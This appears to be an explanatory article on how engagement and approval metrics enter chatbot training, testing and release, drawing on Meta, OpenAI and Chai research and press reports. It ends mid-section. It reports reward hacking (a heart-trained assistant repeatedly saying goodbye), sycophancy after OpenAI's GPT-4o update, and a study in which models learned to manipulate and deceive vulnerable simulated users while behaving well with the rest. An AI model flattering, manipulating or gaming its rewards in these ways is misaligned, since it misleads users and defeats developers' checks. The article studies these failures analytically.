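# What leaks, lawsuits and press accounts can show about a chatbot's training objectives

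## Where a usage metric can enter the making of a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on text and then revises, often several times a year. Journalists, critics and plaintiffs frequently say that companies "optimize" these products "for engagement", meaning roughly that companies build them to keep people using them. The phrase doesn't specify how. A company might use a usage figure to guide training, to choose between two finished versions, or to decide whether to release a new version at all. The figure might also be a business goal that has no effect on the model.

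People who study social media ran into the same ambiguity earlier. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives four readings of the claim that "platforms maximize X". X can be a company-wide goal; a team's goal over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who did not receive the team's new features; a number that staff check in a one- or two-week experiment before they launch a feature; or a term in the formula that ranks posts.

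Chatbot companies use the word "optimize" just as loosely. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it uses that return figure in training, testing or release decisions, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the figure has ever affected the model.

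### From pretrained model to release

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to handle vague requests better. When someone types "help with my garden", the current version guesses what the person needs, and the staff want the next version to ask. The company, the update and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the process OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

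Making a chatbot starts with pretraining, in which the company trains a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences. This further training, called post-training, shapes much of the manner that users notice in a chatbot.

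Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Staff collect conversations with ideal replies, written by people or existing models, and train the model to reproduce those replies token by token. For the garden problem, they might add a few thousand examples in which the reply to a vague request is a short clarifying question.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a prompt and a scoring system rates them. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is called the reward signal. Developers normally combine several, such as scores for correctness, safety and how much users like the reply, and choose how much each one counts. Nobody can score millions of replies by hand, so the company trains a second model, the reward model,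 to predict a human judgement or a piece of human behaviour, and uses its predictions as scores. Fine-tuning gives the model a particular reply to copy, whereas reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains, only indicates which replies are better. The model can therefore learn habits that the company did not choose, because they raise the score.

Teams try many small changes and end up with several candidate versions of a chatbot. Suppose there are three. The sparing version asks a question only when the request is vague. The inquisitive version has overgeneralized from its training and ends nearly every reply with a question. The terse version rarely asks anything.

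The candidates next go through offline evaluations, which test mathematics, coding, quality of conversation and personality on fixed sets of prompts, with no live users. Staff also talk to each candidate, and safety evaluations can block a version outright. The terse version is eliminated because it does badly in mathematics.

The remaining two go into an A/B test, a live experiment in which the company randomly assigns some users to a candidate and others to the current version. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than luck would explain must come from the versions and not from who used them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots, reports that Meta typically gave each group a tenth of the traffic and read the results after a week. The models' weights stay fixed during the test. OpenAI says the results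 it looks at include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

People at the company then weigh all this and decide what to release. They monitor the new version after release and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. They can also train the next version on conversations with the released one, so an unintended habit in one update may influence the next.

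### Using a chatbot and approving of it

An engagement metric, such as daily active users, session length or messages per conversation, measures how much people use a product. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) divides these metrics into those that cover a single session and those that track whether people come back for another. The daily return rate is the second kind. If 1,000 people use a chatbot on Monday and 400 of them use it again on Tuesday, the rate is 40 percent. Companies also call daily, weekly or monthly return rates "retention."

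A feedback signal is a user's judgement of a response, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Some researchers use different terms: Cunningham and colleagues count a "like" as engagement and treat retention as something separate. For chatbots, it is more useful to distinguish what people do from how they rate the responses, because the two can differ.

A chatbot's approval rating and return rate can move in opposite directions. Someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping, gets the right answer and gives it a thumbs-up has no reason to come back, so they raise the approval rating and lower the return rate. An office worker who marks down half the chatbot's answers but opens it every morning, because their employer pays for no other, has the opposite effect.

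*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in people's feelings towards an AI. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a warm model that sought a relationship with them, and others got a cool, formal one. Participants rated how likeable and engaging they found the model and, each week, how sad they felt when the conversations ended. For most people, liking and attachment rose or fell together, but 23.0 percent grew more attached while liking the model less, and 13.8 percent came to like it more without growing attached. The trial leaves open how many would have come back unprompted, because participants kept to a schedule and reported sadness at parting rather than choosing whether to return.

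The trial also found that the warm models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. A rating that a company collects after someone's first conversation can therefore be a poor guide to that person's opinion a month later.

In records from a live product, users' approval was weakly correlated with whether they came back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a thumbs-up ratio ten points higher on a person's first day with Meta's assistant was associated with only 5 percent higher odds of being active in the second week.

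Neither kind of number measures whether the chatbot helped the user. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl. The paper's mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever it appeals, and a reflective self, which can decide to leave only when the impulsive self is idle. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. In the model, longer sessions mean happier users if there is no impulsive self. If there is one, sessions can lengthen while the user gets less out of them, until the reflective self stops opening the app. Session length would then be up while the return rate was down. The model is about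 feeds of posts, and typing to a chatbot takes more effort than scrolling, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect carries over.

### The daily return rate in four places

In the invented company's A/B test, the current version has a daily return rate of 40 percent. The sparing version has the same rate and better thumbs ratings. The inquisitive version has a rate of 41 percent and slightly worse thumbs ratings. What the company does next depends on how it uses the return rate.

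**Reward signal.** The return rate describes people over two days, but a reward has to attach to a single reply, so the company would need a reward model that estimates, from a conversation and a reply, how likely the user is to come back the next day. That is hard to do well, and developers may use an easier measure instead. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes rewarding replies that are likely to keep the conversation going, with thirty-day retention as one of the outcomes. Using the return rate as a reward signal would push the model's weights towards any features of a reply that correlate with next-day visits, including ones nobody at the company had thought of. Those features might include ending with a question or leaving a task half finished.

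**Selection criterion.** A company can use a metric to choose between finished versions of a model. The inquisitive version learned its habit from the fine-tuning examples, and the company keeps it because its return rate is higher, at 41 against 40. No usage data enters training, so the return rate would not alter either version's weights, but it would determine which model, with which existing habits, the public gets. Companies often use a mixture of measures for this. For its search engine Bing, Microsoft weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, because revenue alone would favour covering the page with advertisements.

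**Release gate.** A gate is a condition that a version must meet before release. For instance, its daily return rate must be no more than half a point below the current version's. Both candidates pass, and the company can choose the sparing one for its better ratings. This gate would block versions that lower the return rate too far, without favouring those that raise it.

**Company target.** Management wants the return rate to reach 45 percent by the end of the year. Notifications, a lower price or a faster app might achieve that. The target would not by itself change the model, but it gives staff a reason to use the return rate in one of the other ways.

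A single metric can serve several of these purposes, or different metrics can serve different ones. At Meta, Nie and colleagues based their main reward on the preferences of trained annotators and used engagement metrics to judge the A/B tests, yet they describe the resulting models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". They also chose fine-tuning examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation, which allowed predicted engagement to influence the model's weights without reinforcement learning.

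### Blame, repair and prediction

Suppose that the company released the inquisitive version, and that six months later users complain that it will not let a conversation end.

If the return rate was a reward signal, someone at the company defined a good reply partly by whether the user came back the next day. The company wanted users to return, even if it did not foresee how the chatbot would get them to. If the return rate was the selection criterion, the habit began as an accident of training, and the company is answerable for keeping it after seeing the test results, including the worse ratings. If the return rate was a gate, a critic can make a narrower charge, for example that the company had a less insistent version ready and rejected it because visits fell. If it was only a company target, a critic can object to management's priorities but still has to show how they affected the model.

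The repair also depends on where the metric entered. If it was part of the reward signal, it has changed the weights, so the company would have to remove it and repeat the reinforcement learning, perhaps putting an older version back in service meanwhile. An instruction to ask fewer questions might suppress that habit but leave others that came from the same reward. If the metric was used to choose between versions, the company may still have a stored version that asks fewer questions and could release that. It would also have to change the selection criterion, or the next round of tests could bring the closing questions back. If the metric was a gate that blocks quieter versions, the company would need to loosen the threshold. A company that misdiagnoses the cause can truthfully announce that it has removed engagement from its training rewards without changing the chatbot's behavior, because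 the metric was affecting which version it chose in A/B tests.

The distinction is most useful, but also least clear-cut, when predicting how a model will behave. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, argues that reinforcement learning gives more influence to whatever patterns inside a model led to rewarded actions. Many rounds of reward for next-day visits, across every sort of conversation, could give a model a broad tendency to draw people back. That tendency might appear in situations nobody tested, such as when a user says they want to spend less time with the chatbot. A single choice between two candidates applies far less pressure, so the best guess about an inquisitive version chosen that way is that it asks too many questions and that this is its only problem.

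The contrast weakens when the selection is repeated. The same essay notes that reward no longer fully explains which patterns survive once developers keep revising a model against separate evaluations. If a company picks the version with the highest return rate at every update, and trains each new model on conversations with the previous one, its models may gradually become like the one that rewarding return rate would have produced sooner.

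Observing the chatbot in familiar situations may not show which training history it had. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, two chatbots might both end an answer about tomato plants with a question, one because it overlearned asking clarifying questions and the other because it was rewarded for return visits. When the user types "thanks, goodnight", the first may have nothing left to clarify, while the second may suggest a topic for the morning.

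## Engagement and user approval as training rewards

Before a company can reward a chatbot for how users behave, it has to turn that behaviour into a score for a single reply. Han and colleagues at Meta have published a step-by-step account of how to do this. They wanted the company's assistant, Meta AI, to write replies that users would mark with a heart.

### From a heart on the screen to a change in the weights

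The process starts with logs. A Meta AI user can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, and Meta records the choice with the conversation. Users do this for about one reply in a thousand.

The researchers then turned the logs into labelled examples. Each contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label, which is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. A 0 can mean that the user disliked the reply, liked it but didn't bother to react, or had never discovered the heart. Meta's team collected a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent so that the reward model would have enough of them to learn from.

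The reward model itself was a fairly small version of Llama 3. The team replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, p, and trained it to predict the label, y. Training of this kind reduces a quantity known as cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the user gave a heart, a prediction of 0.9 produces a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 a loss of about 2.3. Because the team had added so many hearts to the data, the predictions run well above the true chance of getting one. That does little harm, since the next stage depends only on which replies score higher than others.

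Developers then combine this score with others. With two scores, the simplest formula is:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores from two reward models, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the developers choose. Meta's team had three reward models. The helpfulness and safety models learned from paid annotators' judgements and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The model for hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each reward model also had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each set influenced training. This differs slightly from adding three scores for the same reply.

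Finally, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training updated the chatbot's weights to make replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. The run took about 10,000 steps and one to two days on 256 specialized chips.

No users take part in this last stage, so any mistake in the reward model's picture of them becomes something the chatbot can learn.

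### Crediting one reply for a return visit

Unlike a heart, which a user gives to one reply, a return visit isn't tied to any particular reply. If someone exchanges twenty messages with a chatbot on Monday about a rental contract, then comes back on Thursday to ask for a soup recipe, any of Monday's twenty replies might have brought them back, or they might have returned only because they needed a recipe. A crude labelling scheme would give all twenty replies a 1. If another user's conversation went just as well but they spent Thursday on a plane, the scheme would give all twenty replies they received a 0.

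These accidents average out with enough data, but the effects are small, so a test needs many users. In the invented company's A/B test, the inquisitive version raised the daily return rate from 40 to 41 percent. Detecting a one-point difference reliably takes about 38,000 users per group, by a standard calculation. If twenty replies contributed equally to that point, measuring one reply's contribution would take 400 times as many users, or about 15 million per group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

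A reward model can work with less data because it pools replies that have features in common. But it may learn features that accompany return visits without causing them. Nie and colleagues found this problem with several kinds of user signal on Meta's social chatbots. The balance of positive and negative labels differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict the labels by recognizing the activity, without judging the reply. Labels that record when users stop talking also partly reflect how long they had to wait for replies. When the chatbot company Chai Research delayed its replies by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*.

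Return visits are also slow to measure, because a company has to keep the same people on the same chatbot for thirty days to learn its thirty-day retention. Han and colleagues list a next-day return among the signals a developer could use, but they leave long-term signals such as retention to future work, warning that these are much harder to model.

Developers therefore tend to use events closer to the reply. Chai's researchers used whether the user sent another message, and Nie and colleagues used whether the user did so within ten minutes. A shorter interval makes it easier to connect the event to a reply, but it also makes the event weaker evidence of whether the user will still be using the product next month.

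### What the weights decide

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. A candid reply says that the ending doesn't work and explains why, while a flattering one says that the story is wonderful and she should send it tonight. The primary reward model, trained on expert judgements, scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The approval model, trained on users' reactions, scores them 0.4 and 0.9 respectively.

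If the primary weight is 1, the totals depend on the approval weight as follows.

| Approval weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.5w₁ + 0.9w₂ > 0.8w₁ + 0.4w₂, or w₂ > 0.6w₁. Two companies could therefore both say truthfully that they train on user approval, even though only one of their chatbots would give the woman the flattering reply. An outsider who knows that a company used a signal, but not how much weight it had, can infer little about how the chatbot was trained to respond.

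The threshold also varies from prompt to prompt. If the candid reply led by only 0.70 to 0.65 on the primary score and the approval scores stayed the same, the flattering reply would have the higher total once the approval weight exceeded a tenth of the primary weight. A chatbot trained with a modest approval weight might therefore be honest about a story with an obvious flaw but flattering about one where the two replies' primary scores were closer.

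Even knowing the weights is not enough without knowing the scale of the scores. If the approval model spread its scores twice as widely, the flattering reply would lead by 1.0 on approval instead of 0.5, and the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Chai's reward for continued conversation

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its 2023 paper openly describes a reward based on engagement. In the simplest version, a reply got a label of 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if it was the last reply of the conversation. Another version gave a 0 to any reply after which the user pressed the app's retry button to ask for a different answer.

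Chai used this reward to choose among the chatbot's replies, not to train the chatbot, despite the paper's title. The chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on novels. It wrote four possible replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling. This changes what users read without changing the chatbot's weights, so Chai could have undone it by switching off the reward model. The researchers described the method as a first step towards reinforcement learning. They proposed later fine-tuning the chatbot on the resulting conversations, which would have changed its weights to favor the kind of replies the reward model scored highly.

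They tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for thirty days. The changes below are relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding the chatbot when users continued the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding it for avoiding retries barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. A retry is close to a thumbs-down, since the user has read the reply and rejected it. In this test, then, training on disapproval improved retention more than training on continued use.

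Other measures of approval did less well. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2 percent, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect on length. The paper also went online with placeholders for some of its figures, which is a reason not to rely on its exact decimals. However, the gap between the first two rows of the table is large enough that some imprecision would not erase it.

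### Meta's rewards for approval

Han and colleagues changed the chatbot's model weights. They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version that gave the heart reward a weight of 0.1 got 9.7 percent more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28 percent more. Because hearts are rare, the 28 percent increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

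As the weight on hearts rose, the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent and then by 16 percent, and safety scores also fell. The researchers think some tradeoff between the rewards is unavoidable, because each training run has a limited capacity for change that the rewards have to share.

A review of the replies showed a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye several times in a row.

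This happened because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training examples, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. Users of the versions trained on hearts would have had little reason to complain that the chatbot wouldn't let a conversation end.

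Engagement still influenced the choice of reward, although retention was never itself a reward in the experiment. Before training, the researchers compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down as possible rewards. They chose hearts partly because hearts were more strongly linked to retention than thumbs-up were. A rate of hearts ten points higher on a person's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the person was active in the second week. An outsider who saw only the training code would learn that hearts were the reward, but not that retention had influenced the choice.

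In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so a satisfactory average can hide serious harm to a few people. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product.

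### Predicted behaviour in Meta's social chatbots

Meta used predicted behaviour more sparingly for the social chatbots that Nie and colleagues describe. The team experimented with models that predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. They eventually used only the predictions of the next message and the thumbs-up to choose examples for fine-tuning. Candidate models wrote several replies to messages from real traffic, reward models ranked the replies, and the best reply became a training example if its score was high enough.

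The team judged these predictions unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would favour long answers over useful questions. Like the hearts, thumbs-ups also clustered at the ends of conversations, among the thank-yous and goodnights.

A failed update made the team more cautious. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, but in the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated. They have since treated a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

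The main reward came from the preferences of paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. It therefore reflected the annotators' opinions about engagement, not what users did or whether they approved. The paper describes the chatbots as directly optimized for engagement metrics, but it is unclear what this means. Another passage says such optimization is impossible because nobody can calculate how a small change in the weights would alter the metrics. The paper also describes a combined reward that includes predicted user behaviour, but reports that those predictions were not used in reinforcement learning. Some earlier versions may have used them there, but an outsider cannot be sure, even with a long technical paper to read.

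Other researchers have tried to learn from what users write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses the feedback that users give during a conversation, such as saying they wanted a shorter answer, together with their earlier conversations. A correction like this shows what was wrong with a reply, which a heart or a return visit cannot show. The paper's experiments used a fixed collection of conversations.

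### Thumbs and head-to-head choices at OpenAI

OpenAI has confirmed that it used user approval as a reward. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

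OpenAI did not publish the weights or explain what the primary signal measured. It called its explanation an early assessment and listed changes to memory and fresher data as other possible contributors. Ordinary human ratings can also produce sycophancy, so the flattery alone would not have revealed the new signal.

OpenAI wrote in the post that each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. A combined update can still fail after every part of it has passed. In an invented example using the woman with the short story, the approval weight starts at 0.4 of the primary weight, below the threshold of 0.6. One team raises the approval weight from 0.4 to 0.5, and another makes a change that reduces the effective primary weight from 1 to 0.8. Either change alone brings the ratio to 0.5, and the candid reply still scores higher. Together they bring it to 0.625, which is above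 the threshold, so the chatbot flatters her.

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices of the better of two ChatGPT answers. According to the article, ChatGPT offered such choices millions of times a day, and staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". The reporters attributed this to people involved in training the model. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduced the article's text.

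The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which Nie and colleagues also used for their annotators' rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores predicts how often people will choose answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73 percent of people will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices, and the score can then serve as a reward for any new answer. The Journal article does not give OpenAI's formula, but one of its sources described the same general procedure, in which a model learns to copy users' preferences and the training algorithm can then "max out the score".

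Head-to-head choices avoid some of the problems with heart reactions. Both answers respond to the same message, so a reward model can't predict the choice just by recognizing what the user is doing, and a user who picks one answer has also rejected the other. But the user chooses before sending a story to a magazine or acting on advice, which gives an advantage to answers that are pleasant to read.

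According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and choose one. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

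The same article reported that the approach had markedly increased ChatGPT's daily active users. The training used users' choices between answers, and the rise in daily use was a result that doesn't show daily use was the reward. OpenAI's managers may have liked the method because it raised daily use, much as Meta's researchers preferred hearts partly because of their link to retention.

### The "user signals" memo

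Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google. AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025) dates the memo to 1 December 2025. In the memo, as quoted by Schechner and colleagues, Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the example that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena.

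The phrase "user signals" could cover both approval and engagement. Nie and colleagues use it for thumbs and hearts, but also for whether someone sends another message within ten minutes, which measures engagement. Altman's example points to approval, because LM Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, not by whether those people come back. The Journal's reporters read the memo in a similar way, as a call to make more use of training data that includes one-click feedback. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* summarized their article as OpenAI "doubling down on user feedback to boost engagement". Because that summary combines the signal with its hoped-for result, a reader could easily conclude that engagement was the reward.

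"Better use" also leaves unclear how much weight user approval was meant to have. Altman might have wanted approval to count for more, or he might have wanted cleaner data or a reward model that was harder to fool. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI said it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances feedback with expert review and safety systems. Both statements imply that approval remained part of training, but neither gives a figure for its weight.

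### Whether anyone rewards return visits

No source here shows a frontier laboratory using return rate or time spent as a training reward. OpenAI's two 2025 posts and the Journal article do not report this about ChatGPT. In the August post, OpenAI says it watches whether people come back, but does not call that a reward. Meta comes closer, since it chose fine-tuning examples for its social chatbots partly by predicting whether the user would send another message, but that prediction was only for the next ten minutes. This evidence does not cover Google, xAI or Character.AI. Companies seldom publish their full list of rewards, so even for OpenAI, the lack of a report is only weak evidence that it does not use such rewards.

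Meta has, however, built a model that could supply such a reward. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reads a conversation and a reply and estimates whether the user will start a new session within six hours. Its output has the same form as the score for hearts, so a developer could add it to the formula for R in the same way. The researchers state that they do not use it as a training objective. Meta uses it to choose between checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and to adjust the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation).

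Li and colleagues' results suggest a practical reason for keeping the classifier out of training. They compared its predictions with the outcomes of eight live experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between a new version of the chatbot and the existing one. In 31 of these comparisons, the raw score gave a confident prediction in the wrong direction, even though the team had averaged it over thousands of replies. These errors disappeared after the team calibrated the scores against earlier experiments. But the calibration corrects differences between whole versions of the chatbot, whereas reinforcement learning would have to reward individual replies. It would therefore push the chatbot towards whichever replies the classifier overrates.

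## Engagement in live tests and in the decision to release

A company can train a chatbot without rewarding return visits and still end up with one that draws people back, if it keeps releasing whichever version has the highest return rate in A/B tests.

### From random assignment to a verdict

Suppose that half of a chatbot's users come back the day after they use it, and the staff want to know whether a new version would raise that share. Before the test, they choose the metric, the length of the test and the smallest difference they care about. Software then converts each account number into an effectively random number and uses it to assign the account to the test group, which gets the new version, or the control group, which keeps the old one. Accounts stay in their groups throughout the test because, if people switched halfway, the staff couldn't tell which version had brought them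 back.

At the end, the staff compare the percentage of each group that came back, say 50.2 percent of the test group and 50.0 percent of the control group. The new version may be better, or chance may have put a few more habitual users in the test group. To judge which is more likely, the staff divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Two identical versions would produce a gap that large in 5 percent of tests.

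The standard error shrinks as the groups grow, so the staff can work out beforehand how many users they need:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p is the return rate and d is the difference the test is meant to detect. The 1.96 sets the 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, so it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.002, n is 980,000. The standard error is then about 0.07 points, so any observed gap above 0.14 points is significant.

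OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the April 2025 update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a difference of 0.2 points in the weekly return rate would amount to a million people. OpenAI could detect that difference with two groups of 980,000, which together make up about 0.4 percent of the audience, and could fairly call the test small. An app with 10,000 users in each group could reliably detect only a difference of about two points or more, so its staff could not use the return rate to choose between versions that were nearly alike.

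Rare harms are harder to detect than small changes in an average. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports an OpenAI analysis in which 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the same kind of calculation, a test would need about 34,000 users per group to detect a doubling of that share, and more than 2 million per group to detect a 10 percent increase in it. Even with enough users, staff would find the effect only if they had thought to measure it.

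The choice of metric can also change which version of a chatbot appears better. Nie and colleagues judged Meta's social chatbots by two figures. "Engagement breadth" is the share of periods in the test week in which a person used the chatbot, averaged over everyone in the group. "Engagement depth" is a person's total use over the week, averaged only over people who used the chatbot at all. Depth can rise because a version drives people away. If 50 people in a control group send 20 messages each and another 50 send two each, the average is 11. If a new version causes half of the light users to stop using the chatbot and changes nothing else, the average among those who remain is 14. Depth rises by 27 percent even though the group sends fewer messages. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both, as Meta's team did.

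Companies sometimes act on test results that fall short of the textbook standard. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues ran small A/B tests on three early versions. Some results were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but all the estimates were positive, and the team took this as support for going ahead.

### How far one choice can shape a model

Choosing between finished versions can only exploit differences that training has already produced. Suppose a company has five candidates whose return rates are normally distributed. The best of the five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points, picking the winner instead of a random candidate adds about 0.23 percentage points to the return rate. Extra candidates help less and less. On average, the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best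 of a hundred only 2.51.

These figures assume the company can measure each candidate perfectly. In a real test, part of the winner's lead is usually luck. If random error spreads the results as much as the real differences do, the expected gain from choosing the apparent best of five drops from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.82.

Choosing by return rate affects other habits only to the extent that they correlate with it. If flattery and return rate correlate at 0.5 across the candidates, the winner will on average be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the mean. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much the candidates differ in flattery. This difference might amount to one extra compliment in every few hundred replies if the five versions are nearly identical, but it could be obvious within a day if they came from very different training recipes.

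The choice of which version to release also carries little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice among five candidates carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is only enough to identify one of the five, even if the test included millions of conversations. A reward, by contrast, scores every reply that the model samples during training. In Han and colleagues' training run with hearts, for example, the reward models must have scored at least 40,000 replies. Many of those scores would have been noisy or redundant, but together they could still shape which users a model flatters, on which subjects and in what words.

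### When winners seed the next update

The pressure adds up if each winner becomes the starting point for the next update. In the simplest case, each round keeps the previous winner's whole advantage and produces five new candidates with the same spread. Five rounds then raise the return rate by 5.8 standard deviations, while choosing the best of 25 candidates made all at once would raise it by only about 2. A company would have to make roughly 300 million candidates at once to find one 5.8 standard deviations above the mean. Real updates will gain less than in this simple case, because retraining can lose part of an earlier advantage and the easy improvements run out.

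Meta's social chatbots went through such a process. Nie and colleagues used conversations with each released version to train the next, and rebuilt one of their fine-tuning datasets from recent traffic with every update. Seven of the eight versions after the public launch increased engagement. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2 percent over its predecessor, and version 14 by 11.2 percent. Together, these two updates would have raised depth by 31 percent if both gains lasted. The team cautions that model updates do not account for all the growth in use over the period.

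The team also ran A/B tests on training methods. They trained the same starting model with two reinforcement learning algorithms and switched to the one that produced 1.5 percent more breadth. In another test, they compared training prompts from the latest version's traffic with prompts from older versions' traffic, and the recent prompts led to 10.6 percent more depth. Training methods chosen this way affect every later model, including those that are never A/B tested themselves. Engagement can therefore influence training even when it isn't part of the reward formula.

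Unwanted habits can spread along with a successful version. The share of replies containing emojis jumped in version 11, which had one of the best test results, and stayed high in version 12, which had the worst. The team then changed its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data, and emoji use fell. It is unclear whether the emojis contributed to version 11's success, but the correction shows that habits need not keep accumulating if staff track them. Nie and colleagues tracked a dozen such features across all 15 versions, and several faults grew for a version or two and then receded.

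### Ranking versions and blocking them

A selection criterion always produces a winner, even when every candidate is bad, whereas a release gate can reject them all. Gates vary a good deal in how strongly they favour engagement.

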